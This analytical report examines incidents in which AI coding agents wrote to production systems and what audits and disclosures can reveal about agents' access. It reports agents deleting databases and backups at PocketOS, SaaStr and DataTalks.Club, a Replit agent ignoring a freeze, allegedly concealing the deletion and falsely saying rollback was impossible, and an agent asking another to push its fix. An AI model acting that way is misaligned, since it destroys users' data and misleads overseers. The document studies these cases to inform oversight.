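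Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a safer token. Crane says every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning that it could do anything. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, including some restricted to a single project and environment, but admits that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because the narrower tokens limit where a token works, and only an option meant for outside apps seems to limit what it can do. A token restricted to staging could not have deleted the live volume. But Crane presumably wanted to change the domains of live services, which would have required a production token, and that token might still have been able to delete the volume.

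Published accounts also differ on the date and on whether the data survived. Crane places the deletion on a Friday, the day after a Railway announcement of 23 April, so it happened on 24 April 2026. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page gives the same date. One press report archived in the database gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

When Crane wrote his post on the Saturday, PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup and he was helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records and emails. Tom's Hardware reports that he posted on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, and Railway says PocketOS has all of it. However, the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor also dated 27 April, records "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage.

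Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* also reports a 30-hour outage. In Crane's post, 30 hours is roughly the time between the deletion and his writing about it. By then, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything, but his customers were already working again, with gaps in their records.

Railway now delays every deletion made through its API by 48 hours, and delays deleting the backups as well. It also encourages customers to use its MCP server, a connector that gives AI tools short-lived access and a fixed list of actions. Railway claims that an agent cannot "go rogue" there. The MCP server would have been little help to PocketOS, because its agent used a token stored in a file.

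The delay is the stronger fix because it applies no matter who sends the request, but it covers only deletions that go through Railway. Anyone with the database's own password can still empty the tables inside a volume. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's support forum, docrocket-mad reports such a loss and asks for the recovery that PocketOS got. The first answer was that Railway could do nothing unless the customer had made or enabled backups.

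### Replit and a freeze that existed only in the chat

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people in the business software industry. In July 2025 he spent nine days building an app with Replit, a service that lets people make software by describing it. Replit's agent then deleted the app's production database, which held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company records. According to SaaStr, he had declared a freeze on all changes and repeated it eleven times in capital letters.

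An administrator can freeze the online shop's code by locking the main branch, which blocks changes from anyone without bypass rights. Lemkin could only ask the agent to stop making changes because, according to SaaStr, Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze.

Replit had given the agent its access. At the time, each Replit app used one database for both development and live data, so an agent experimenting with an unfinished feature was working on customers' records. SaaStr admits it never imagined this. PocketOS's token was one company's mistake, but Replit had set this default for its customers in general. The incident therefore revealed that agents had production write access at an unknown number of other organisations, many of which had probably never thought about it.

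Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion. Fortune (2025) quotes him as writing that the agent "deleted data from the production database" and that this should never be possible. The count of warnings and the claim that the agent tried to conceal the deletion come from Lemkin's account.

The agent told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back. He recovered the data anyway, and The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback feature that covered database changes. The agent also said it had "panicked" on seeing empty query results, and many reports repeated this. But a language model that is asked why it did something will produce a plausible answer that may not describe what led to the action, and this agent had just been wrong about whether a rollback was possible. For the same reason, the written "confession" that Crane quotes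 is poor evidence of why that model broke its rules, though it is good evidence that the model could recite them.

Replit has since separated its development and production databases. Its current documentation says that the agent cannot modify the production database and reads live data through a read-only copy. The agent can still change the structure of the development database, such as by removing a column, and publishing the app applies that change to the production database. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval from the user, who often chose the service because they don't write code. If someone renames a column and doesn't confirm the rename when asked, the data in that column is lost.

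### DataTalks.Club and a clean-up that went too far

Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, which runs free data engineering courses. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) and other news outlets covered his accident, which his *How I Dropped Our Production Database* dates to the night of 26 February.

He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure according to written files. Terraform keeps a "state file" that lists what it has already built. The accident took four steps:

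1. Grigorev wanted to host a second website. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he added it to the Terraform setup that ran his course platform. Claude advised him to keep the two apart, and he overruled it.
2. He had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore assumed that nothing existed, and Claude began building duplicates of the platform. Grigorev noticed and stopped it.
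3. He asked Claude to delete the duplicates. Meanwhile he fetched the old Terraform folder and pointed Claude to it. Claude unpacked the folder, which replaced the current state file with one that listed the real platform.
4. Claude announced that it would be simpler to delete everything through Terraform, and ran the command `terraform destroy`.

The command deleted the servers, the network and the database, along with two and a half years of students' homework and projects. It also deleted the automatic backups.

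Grigorev had deliberately let the agent run Terraform, and he was at the keyboard. He read Claude's proposal and let it continue because it sounded logical. Requiring him to click to approve the run would probably not have prevented the deletion unless he had also read the list of what Terraform was about to delete. He was experienced with the tool; Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* notes that he teaches Terraform in his own courses.

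By his account, Amazon Web Services staff found a backup that his console did not show and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. To get a quick answer, he had to buy a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his bill.

PocketOS was saved in much the same way. In both cases, one command destroyed the backups the customer could see, but a copy that only the supplier could reach survived. If an agent's credential can delete a backup, the backup offers little protection from that agent.

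Grigorev then stopped letting agents run his Terraform commands or write Terraform files. He now reviews every plan and carries out every deletion himself. He also switched on deletion protection and set up backups that Terraform does not manage, with a nightly test that restores one. None of the companies that published trials of AI approval has reported withdrawing access in this way, but they had let AI approve low-risk code changes, while Grigorev had given agents the power to delete his whole platform.

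### Amazon's disputed outages

The February 2026 Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’* reported that an Amazon Web Services system went down for 13 hours in December after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. Four unnamed people told the newspaper that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment".

Amazon answered that the cause was user error. It says someone misconfigured a role (a set of permissions), and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or with a manual action. It describes the event as a brief interruption to Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions. It calls the newspaper's report of a second incident at Amazon Web Services entirely false.

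The dispute is mainly about blame. According to Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, a digest of press coverage, Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but in this case it had its operator's permissions, which were wider than expected. Amazon's explanation is consistent with this account, although its statement doesn't say what Kiro did.

Amazon also says that it has since added "mandatory peer review for production access". This suggests that, even by Amazon's own account, no second person had to approve such access in December. The phrase could mean that a colleague now approves each change to production, or only the decision to give someone access. Either would be close to what the two Google engineers proposed in 2019, when the concern was people running quick scripts.

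A second dispute, in March, concerned Amazon's shopping site, which had four severe incidents in one week, including about six hours when customers could not check out. The Financial Times reported in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible, had told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior colleague to sign off any AI-assisted change.

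Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, compares the leaked documents with Amazon's denials. An early version of a briefing note listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, but somebody removed those words before the meeting. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, it says, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also says that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools are false.

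If Amazon is right, a person made the change, so the AI tool needed no write access. Even if the newspaper is right, the AI-assisted code may still have been reviewed. Liguori wrote in 2020 that Amazon's pipelines blocked any change that a team member had not reviewed. A rule requiring senior sign-off would have made that existing review stricter.

Both sides may also be describing the same policy. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports a 90-day "code safety reset" that requires engineers to get two reviews before deploying a change to any of 335 critical systems. If that applies to every change, whether a person or an AI wrote it, Amazon can truthfully deny making a rule specifically for people who use AI. The peer review added after December is better evidence that a company restored human approval, because Amazon announced it and nobody disputes it.

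### What a deletion can prove

Each of these deletions shows that an agent could write to production, and that no approval stopped it on that occasion. (For Amazon, this depends on the newspaper's sources being right about Kiro.) They are much weaker evidence that anyone had chosen to trust the agent with so much:

| Case | How the agent got write access | Could a person have stopped the command? |
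|---|---|---|
| SaaStr | Replit's default setup | Not through any control that Replit offered |
| Amazon Web Services | An operator's role that was too broad | Normally two people would have had to approve |
| DataTalks.Club | Its founder let it run Terraform | Yes, but he thought the command was safe |
| PocketOS | A token in an unrelated file | Unclear |

Only Grigorev knowingly gave an agent the access it used. Engineers at Amazon reportedly meant to let Kiro make changes, but not with such broad permissions. At SaaStr and PocketOS, the people in charge learned what the agent could do when it caused damage. At least two of these four cases are therefore not evidence of growing confidence in agents.

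All four incidents also involve direct changes to production. None began with an agent merging its own pull request, which is the kind of access Intercom describes. Such merges can still cause harm, but the harm is less likely to be publicized. A team can usually revert a bad merge, and an outage caused by one looks like any other bug, whereas a founder who loses a database is likely to talk about it. Reported incidents are therefore a poor guide to the risks of letting agents merge and deploy.

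### Incident collections and the missing denominator

Several organisations collect reports of harm from AI, but their totals don't measure how much access agents have. The AI Incident Database, which groups press reports by event, lists PocketOS as incident 1469, with three reports, and Replit as incident 1152, with five. Incidents are numbered across the whole collection, so the numbers don't count agents that damaged production. The number of reports reflects how much attention a case got. Replit has more reports, even though Lemkin was still building his app, while PocketOS's customers had people arriving to collect cars.

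The entries can also go out of date. The database's title for the Replit case still refers to "Loss of Production Data". Its PocketOS entry mentions the recovery and is more accurate than the OECD's. The OECD's monitor carries a disclaimer that its contents do not represent the organisation's official views, and its PocketOS summary is labelled as AI-generated. The monitor classed the case by the harm that the deletion caused, and an agent that holds the same kind of token but never misuses it causes no harm to record.

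The main obstacle to using incidents as a measure of prevalence is that nobody has good figures for how often agents cause serious accidents or how many of those accidents become public. Suppose *N* agents have write access to production, each has a probability *p* of causing a serious accident in a year, and the public hears of a share *q* of those accidents. The expected number of public accidents a year is then *N* × *p* × *q*. Four public accidents would fit 4,000 agents if *p* were 1% and *q* were 10%, or 400,000 agents if *p* were 0.1% and *q* were 1%. The count therefore gives little more than a minimum number of agents with access. It can't show a trend either, because a rise might mean more agents with access, worse accidents, or more interest from journalists.

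The share of accidents that becomes public surely also depends on who had them. Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane are founders who could publish without asking anyone, and Lemkin and Grigorev already wrote for large audiences. Crane was also trying to get Railway's attention while his data was missing. At Amazon, unnamed employees disclosed the details, and the company contested them. If small firms publicised half of their accidents and large firms 2%, we would read about 25 small-firm accidents for every large-firm one, even if both groups had the same number of accidents.

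Near misses are even harder to count. Human review stopped the Anthropic agent that asked another agent to push its fix, and the public knows about the attempt only because Clinton chose to write about it. Firms whose safeguards work have little to report to an incident collection, and others may have avoided harm by luck without knowing it.

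## What outsiders can see, and who may inspect the rest

Most firms never describe what their agents may do, so an outsider has to look for evidence in records that somebody keeps for another purpose. Some of these records are public. Others are open only to the firm, its auditor or a regulator:

| Record | Who can use it | Rights it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Public repositories | Anyone | Merge, sometimes deploy |
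| Platform operators' logs | The operator, and each customer for its own account | Merge, and deploy if the platform runs the pipeline |
| SOC 2 audits | The auditor, and customers who get the full report | All three, for the systems the audit covers |
| Payment card assessments | The assessor and the firm | All three, for systems that handle card data |
| Sarbanes-Oxley audits | The auditor; investors see only the conclusion | All three, for systems that feed the accounts |
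| EU financial supervision | The supervisor | All three, at financial firms |

### Traces in public repositories

If the online shop's repository were public, anyone could open the page for the postcode fix and see whether a bot account had approved it. A bot's approval is the most direct public sign of an AI approver, but it doesn't show whether the approval made any difference. A colleague may have approved the change as well, or the shop may not require approvals at all. An agent that approves through an ordinary user account looks like a colleague to outsiders.

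Policy files can reveal more, because a team writes them before any change arrives. A researcher could search public repositories for `.claude/approvals.yml` and read which paths each team has delegated to Claude. Counting the files would overstate how many teams let Claude approve changes, since some teams use observe-only mode and others require human review for every change. The count would also miss teams that rely on Copilot, because administrators turn on its approvals in GitHub's settings, which aren't public.

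A developer can sign a commit with a cryptographic key, and GitHub then marks the commit as verified. The mark shows only that whoever made the commit had access to that key. An agent working in the developer's terminal may be able to sign with the same key, so the mark isn't evidence that the developer read the code. When someone merges on GitHub's website, GitHub signs the resulting commit with its own key, so an outsider learns even less about who reviewed it.

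These traces mostly concern merging. A public repository may also list its deployments, which can show that a release began automatically after a merge. But when an agent sends a command directly to a live database, the public sees nothing unless somebody reports the damage.

Bot accounts are at least easy to count. Tianzhou (2026), in *The State of Coding AI on GitHub*, used GH Archive, a public record of GitHub events, and found that AI coding tools wrote over 60% of the pull request reviews by bots, up from about 20% at the start of 2025. This isn't AI's share of all code review, because the total leaves out reviews by people. It also doesn't separate approvals from comments. Tianzhou calls his numbers a floor because he counts only bot accounts.

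### Why a fast merge is weak evidence

Anyone can work out how long a public pull request stayed open. If an agent's change merged after four minutes, it is natural to assume that nobody read it. Amplifying's figures for July and August 2026, which cover repositories of all sizes, show how loosely speed and review are connected:

| Agent | Merged pull requests with a human reviewer | Time to merge |
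|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 66.7% | 25 minutes |
| Cursor | 40% | 47 minutes |
| Claude Code | 31.7% | 20 minutes |
| Codex | 20% | 20 minutes |
| Jules | 18.4% | 85 minutes |
| ZCode | 14.2% | 13 minutes |
| Devin | 13.3% | 22 minutes |

The table shows little relationship between time to merge and review rate. Copilot's and Devin's pull requests took almost the same time to merge, but people reviewed five times as many of Copilot's. Jules's pull requests took the longest to merge and had one of the lowest review rates. Each row covers at most 120 pull requests (87 for Jules), so small differences mean little.

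One reason is that the time is measured only from when the pull request opens. A developer might spend an hour on the postcode fix with Codex, read every line, then open the pull request and merge it within a minute. Another developer might let an agent open one at six in the evening, go home, and merge it unread the next morning. The second change would look much more carefully reviewed than the first.

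Within a single firm, merge speed can be more informative. At Vercel, Phamous and colleagues found that changes that skipped review took a median of 0.5 hours to merge, compared with 2.3 hours for reviewed ones. This difference still doesn't let an outsider classify a particular change, and it helps to find unreviewed changes only if the outsider knows roughly how common they are. Vercel's median means that about half of its unreviewed changes merged within 30 minutes. Suppose that 20% of reviewed changes also merge that quickly (an invented figure). At a firm where half of all changes skip review, 71% of the fast merges would be unreviewed. At a firm where only a tenth skip review, the share would be 22%.

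Merge speed is stronger evidence in extreme cases. If a 2,000-line pull request merges 40 seconds after it opens, nobody read it carefully on GitHub, although its author may have read it beforehand.

### What the platforms could count

GitHub has many of the facts that outsiders lack. It checks each pull request against the repository's rules before merging, so it has a record of how many approvals the rules required and which accounts gave them. Let *k* be the number of approvals required, *h* the number from people and *b* the number from AI systems. Leaving aside code owners and bypass rights, the change could not have merged without AI approval if *h* < *k* ≤ *h* + *b*. No person approved the change if *h* = 0.

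These are different counts. If a repository requires two approvals and gets one from a colleague and one from Copilot, Copilot's approval is decisive, but a person still approved the change. If the repository requires none and nobody approves, *h* is 0, but there is no AI approval either. AI replaces human approval in the cases where *k* is at least 1, *h* is 0 and *b* is at least *k*.

GitHub already separates Copilot's approvals from its assessments, so it could count the approvals. Its best-known figure instead measures Copilot's share of code reviews, and is widely repeated as a claim that Copilot takes part in about one in five. GitHub wrote on 5 March 2026, in the post announcing 60 million Copilot reviews, that Copilot "now" accounts for "more than one in five code reviews on GitHub", after usage had grown tenfold since April 2025.

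That was six months before Copilot could give an approval that counted, so the figure includes no such approvals. It also counts reviews, not changes. Suppose ten pull requests each get four reviews from colleagues and one from Copilot. Copilot has written 20% of the reviews, and people have reviewed every change. If colleagues instead review eight of the ten once each, and Copilot alone reviews the other two, Copilot's share is still 20%, but two changes have had no human review. The figure also covers code that people wrote, which makes it even less useful for judging how firms supervise agents.

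GitHub also reported that more than 12,000 organisations had Copilot review every pull request automatically, and that Copilot made no comment in 29% of reviews. In March, a Copilot review did not count as an approval, even if it contained no comments.

The great majority of Copilot's reviews were probably in private repositories. The announcement's total of sixty million reviews in about eleven months averages roughly 5.5 million a month. Tianzhou found 91,596 Copilot reviews in the public record for the 30 days to 10 March, which is under 2% of that average. The two totals may be based on different definitions of a review, and the public record may have gaps.

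GitHub gives its customers more detail about their own use of Copilot. GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics now identify active and passive Copilot code review users* (2026) separates people who engage with Copilot's reviews from people whose pull requests it reviews automatically. In GitHub's example, an administrator can report that Copilot covers 100% of repositories but only 60% of users actively engage with its reviews. GitHub's *Copilot code review user counts now aggregate in usage metrics API* (2026) describes daily, weekly and monthly totals for both groups. These totals would help a firm find developers who ignore the AI reviewer, but they count users, so they don't show how many changes merged on its approval.

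GitLab offers its customers logs of what agents did. Its *How to govern agentic AI, MCPs, and AI code assistants* (2026) advises them to link every agent action to the person who requested it, send agents' activity to the firm's usual audit trail, and track measures such as the revert rate of AI-assisted changes. Such a log shows who set the task but not whether that person approved the result, and an outsider who saw a human name on every entry could easily mistake a request for approval.

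Few people will see the log. According to GitLab's *AI audit event report*, only Owners of the firm's top-level group can view the records, which cover GitLab's own Duo agents. GitLab's *Audit AI events* explains that customers who run GitLab on their own servers can also run the gateway that produces these records, so GitLab itself may lack records from some of its most security-conscious customers.

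The companies that make agents could supply some of the missing data. Anthropic, for instance, could count how many approvals Claude submits, though it would need GitHub's rules to tell which were decisive. Production writes are harder to track because a database host sees a valid credential and a command, as Railway did with PocketOS, and can't tell whether a person or an agent sent it. The agent's maker may be able to see the command, but not whether the database was live or a test copy.

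### SOC 2 and the meaning of "approves"

An auditor can look at private records that platforms don't publish. Many software firms pay for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines their controls over matters such as security. The accountant uses criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Criterion CC8.1 in its *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) requires a firm to authorise, test, approve and document changes to "infrastructure, data, software, and procedures". These categories cover merges, deployments and production writes. For example, an agent that rewrites every address in the shop's database has changed data, even though it never opened a pull request.

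CC8.1 doesn't require the approver to be human. Each criterion comes with "points of focus", which describe what a good control usually includes, though a firm doesn't have to address every one. The relevant point refers only to "a process" to approve changes before implementation. However, the document defines security partly in terms of controls that prevent or detect the circumvention of segregation of duties, which is harder to reconcile with an agent that approves its own work.

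The institute revised the points of focus in 2022 but not the criteria. Accounting firms summarise the revision differently. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) lists two new points on managing changes, one about software patches and one about resilience. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* adds that firms should enforce segregation of duties so that no one can approve or test their own work. An auditor who follows Wolf & Company would have to decide whether two copies of the same model count as separate parties.

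More specific guidance may exist. According to TianPan.co (2026), a technology blog, COSO published guidance on generative AI in February 2026 that extends its internal-control framework, which the SOC 2 criteria follow, to AI-driven changes. The same post recommends that automated checks flag possible violations first, and that people then read the flagged reports instead of the code. This would give an auditor more consistent records, but a "human review" in those records would no longer imply that a person had read the change.

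Much depends on how the firm describes its own controls. If the firm states that an engineer approves every change, an AI-only approval breaks the control, even if the change is flawless. The same merge complies if the firm's description allows an AI system to approve low-risk changes and the change qualifies. A clean report therefore shows that the firm followed its stated process, but the reader has to check that process to learn whether it includes a person.

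In *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, a post on a forum run by the compliance-software company Vanta, a practitioner called RK asks how other firms define "approval" in their control descriptions and whether any has passed an audit with no human approver. RK also asks how to stop Vanta's automated test from flagging merges without human approval as failures. Firms that change their settings to prevent these warnings will lose a fairly reliable internal count of the changes that no person approved.

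Auditors also usually test samples. If 2% of the shop's changes broke its approval rule and an auditor picked 25 at random, the chance that none of the 25 broke the rule would be 0.98²⁵, or about 60%. A sample of that size is good for finding a rule that people often ignore, but an agent that occasionally bypasses the rule when merging could go undetected for years.

### Card payments and an unexpected incentive

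Firms that handle payment cards must follow PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard. Its explicit rule on code review has loosened. Stanford University's policy restates an older version, under which someone other than the author reviewed each change, by hand or automatically, and management approved the results before release.

The newer version attaches those conditions only to manual reviews. WithPCI's *6.2.3.1 If manual code reviews are performed for bespoke and custom software* reproduces the text of version 4.0.1. If a firm reviews code manually before release, the reviewers must be "individuals other than the originating code author", and management must review and approve the change. The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 6.2.3.1* says "management" can be anyone with formal responsibility for releases who is neither the author nor the reviewer. WithPCI notes that the general requirement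 above this one lets a firm review code manually, automatically or both ways.

Taken literally, this gives a firm a reason to avoid human review. If a colleague reads the firm's new payment code, a manager must be involved too. If only an automated tool reads it, the rule about reviewers and managers doesn't apply. The standard was presumably written with security scanners in mind, and an assessor might not accept a language model's review as equivalent to a scan.

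However, Requirement 6.5.1 of the same standard calls for documented approval by "authorized parties" for every change to production systems in scope. It doesn't expressly rule out an AI system as an authorized party, but a firm's assessor might not accept that reading.

Older readings of the rule also still circulate. *Code Reviews*, which the compliance company SecurityMetrics updated in November 2026, still cites the rule by its previous number and describes it as requiring a reviewer other than the author, whether the review is manual or automatic. A firm that followed this advice would require more independence than the rule's current text does.

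### Sarbanes-Oxley

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 governs financial reporting by companies listed in the United States, and many engineers know it as the reason they can't release their own code. Section 404 requires management to assess the company's internal control over financial reporting each year, and at larger companies the outside auditor must also give an opinion. The Act doesn't mention code review, but companies adopt separation of duties as one of the controls to satisfy Section 404. If one employee acting alone could change the billing program and release the change, the company would struggle to show that its revenue figures were reliable.

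Earthly, which sells a tool for collecting compliance evidence, takes this to mean that the author, the approver and the deployer must all be different, and maps that rule to Sarbanes-Oxley controls. Its reading is stricter than the statute. A firm could still meet the rule in form only, by having one agent write a billing change, another approve it and a third deploy it, all running on the same model.

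Outsiders learn little from the resulting audit. A company's annual report gives management's conclusion on internal control and discloses any material weakness, a flaw that could let a significant error in the accounts go undetected. An agent's permission to merge billing code would appear there only if it contributed to such a flaw. The Act also doesn't apply to systems that have no effect on the accounts, such as the shop's product reviews.

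### Vercel's and Intercom's claims

Vercel and Intercom both say they remained compliant after adopting AI approval. Phamous and colleagues write that compliance frameworks require a well-defined programme for managing changes, "not specifically manual peer review". The text of CC8.1 supports this claim for SOC 2, the only framework they name. They also argue that the classifier's written reasons make better records than the old approvals, many of which had no comment.

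This is a fair defence of the paperwork, but an auditor who knows why a change was called low-risk still doesn't know whether anyone checked that the code worked. Vercel also says it kept its SOC 2 compliance throughout the trial, but gives no auditor's name or opinion.

Intercom does name its auditor, Schellman, which it consulted before expanding the system. Intercom says it worked with Schellman to confirm that its process met the requirements of SOC 2, two ISO standards (one on information security and one on managing AI), the US health-privacy law HIPAA and AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, "among others". The list does not include PCI DSS or Sarbanes-Oxley. Intercom's claim is stronger than Vercel's, but Intercom is still the only source for what Schellman concluded.

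Intercom also argues that an auditor gets the same evidence whether a human or an AI approved a change, because the system records the comments, the decision, the test results and the merge. That is probably right for most controls, but to check segregation of duties, an auditor has to know who or what approved the change. At Intercom, an AI system approves some of the changes that Claude writes.

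The claims are plausible, but they cover only the frameworks each company names. They also show that an auditor can accept a process without judging whether it is better than the one it replaced. Even if an auditor finds that AI approval works as Intercom described it, customers might still prefer that a person read the code.

### Who may read an audit report

Outsiders may be unable to check these claims in the audit report, because Schellman's *SOC 2 vs. SOC 3 Explained* (2022) describes SOC 2 reports as restricted. The usual readers are the firm's leaders, its customers, the customers' auditors and some prospective customers, who may have to sign a non-disclosure agreement. A customer could therefore learn how Intercom defines approval but be forbidden to tell anyone else.

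The public can read a SOC 3 report if the firm chooses to buy one. It gives the auditor's opinion and a shortened description of the system, but leaves out the tests and their results. Amazon and Microsoft publish theirs, according to Sensiba's *Why You Can’t Freely Share Your SOC 2 Report*. A reader could learn that controls over changes were effective, but not whether a person approved the changes.

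The full report comes in two types. According to AICPA, a type 2 report covers a period and includes the results of tests of whether the controls worked during it, while a type 1 report has neither the tests nor an opinion on whether the controls worked in operation. The firm also writes the description that sets the system's boundaries, so the report might never mention an agent with write access to an internal database outside those boundaries.

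A type 2 report can reveal a lot about how well a firm controls its production credentials. EY surveyed over 2,000 SOC reports used in its clients' 2024 and 2025 financial audits. In the SOC 2 reports, 40% of the deviations (cases where a control didn't work as described) concerned access to systems. Many of these will be routine failures, such as a former employee's account that nobody closed. A forgotten token like the one at PocketOS is a similar failure, but an auditor can test only the credentials that the firm knows about.

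Customers have some influence over what a SOC 2 audit tests, because a firm's objectives include the commitments it makes to its customers, which can differ from one customer to another. A large customer of the shop's software supplier could demand a contract that requires a person to approve every change to billing code. CC8.1 doesn't contain that requirement, but the supplier's auditor would then have reason to test it.

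### What European law reaches

Since 17 January 2025, Article 9 of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA, unrelated to the DORA research programme cited earlier) has required financial firms to record, test, assess, approve and verify all changes to their technology systems in a controlled manner. The requirement covers an agent's merges, deployments and direct changes to infrastructure.

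More detailed rules under the Act require the functions that approve changes to be independent of those that request or carry them out. The rules don't expressly require a human approver, so a bank could argue that a separately run AI approver is independent. Its supervisor could ask for the records and reject the argument, but the public probably wouldn't hear about the argument or its rejection.

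The EU's AI Act is less likely to matter. Its strictest duties, which do not yet apply, concern "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. A coding agent that fixes a checkout page isn't one of these. But a company that sells software for screening applicants would need a quality management system with procedures for managing changes to it, and those procedures would cover an agent with the right to merge such changes. The Act also requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system while it is in use, but that is different from requiring a person to approve each change to its code.

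### What a useful disclosure would contain

None of these channels gives the public the numbers needed to judge a grant, but a firm could publish them in one table. For each right and risk tier, the table would show the number of changes, how many an agent wrote, and how many of those had no human approval. It would also show how many of the unapproved changes a person checked later and how many the firm reverted.

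The two firms below and their figures are invented. Each firm merged 1,000 changes in a quarter. Agents wrote 850 of them, and 500 of those merged without human approval. People approved every change written by a person, so both firms could truthfully announce that half of their changes merge without human approval. Each percentage in the tables is a share of the number in the column to its left.

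Firm A (invented):

| Right and risk tier | Changes | Written or run by agents | No human approval | Checked later | Reverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, low | 600 | 550 (92%) | 500 (91%) | 100 (20%) | 3 |
| Merge, high | 400 | 300 (75%) | 0 | – | – |
| Deploy, low | 600 | 550 (92%) | 0 | – | – |
| Deploy, high | 400 | 300 (75%) | 0 | – | – |
| Production write, low | 30 | 0 | – | – | – |
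| Production write, high | 20 | 0 | – | – | – |

Firm B (invented):

| Right and risk tier | Changes | Written or run by agents | No human approval | Checked later | Reverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, low | 600 | 500 (83%) | 150 (30%) | 0 | 0 |
| Merge, high | 400 | 350 (88%) | 350 (100%) | 7 (2%) | 3 |
| Deploy, low | 600 | 500 (83%) | 150 (30%) | 0 | 0 |
| Deploy, high | 400 | 350 (88%) | 350 (100%) | 7 (2%) | 3 |
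| Production write, low | 200 | 180 (90%) | 180 (100%) | 0 | 2 |
| Production write, high | 50 | 40 (80%) | 40 (100%) | 0 | 0 |

Firm A lets agents merge low-risk changes, but a person approves every release to customers. At Firm B, merging a change triggers its deployment, so agents released 500 changes to customers without human approval, 350 of them high-risk. They also ran 220 unapproved commands on live systems. Both firms reverted three in 500 merges, but Firm A's three were low-risk changes such as wording, while Firm B's might have been errors in people's bills.

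The last row for Firm B shows zero reversals among 40 high-risk production writes, which could mean that every command was correct or that an agent deleted something nobody could restore. The firm should therefore report separately any damage it couldn't undo.

The firm would also have to publish its definitions. Readers need to know which files fall in each tier, because the firm could make Firm B's table look like Firm A's by calling billing code low-risk. They also need to know whether the developer who launched an agent can count as its approver, and the studies of public repositories differ on this. If the firm also reported reverts among the changes that people approved in the same tier, readers could compare them with the last column.

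The firm's code-hosting and deployment records already contain most of this information, though some agents' work is not labeled. An auditor testing the approval process could check a sample of changes against the published table with little extra work. Few firms would volunteer numbers like Firm B's, so if publication were voluntary, the tables would tend to come from firms like Firm A.

The table would also count only the rights that agents used, so PocketOS might have reported no production writes by agents in any quarter before April 2026. A firm would need to add a list of the credentials its agents could reach, after searching for any it had forgotten.
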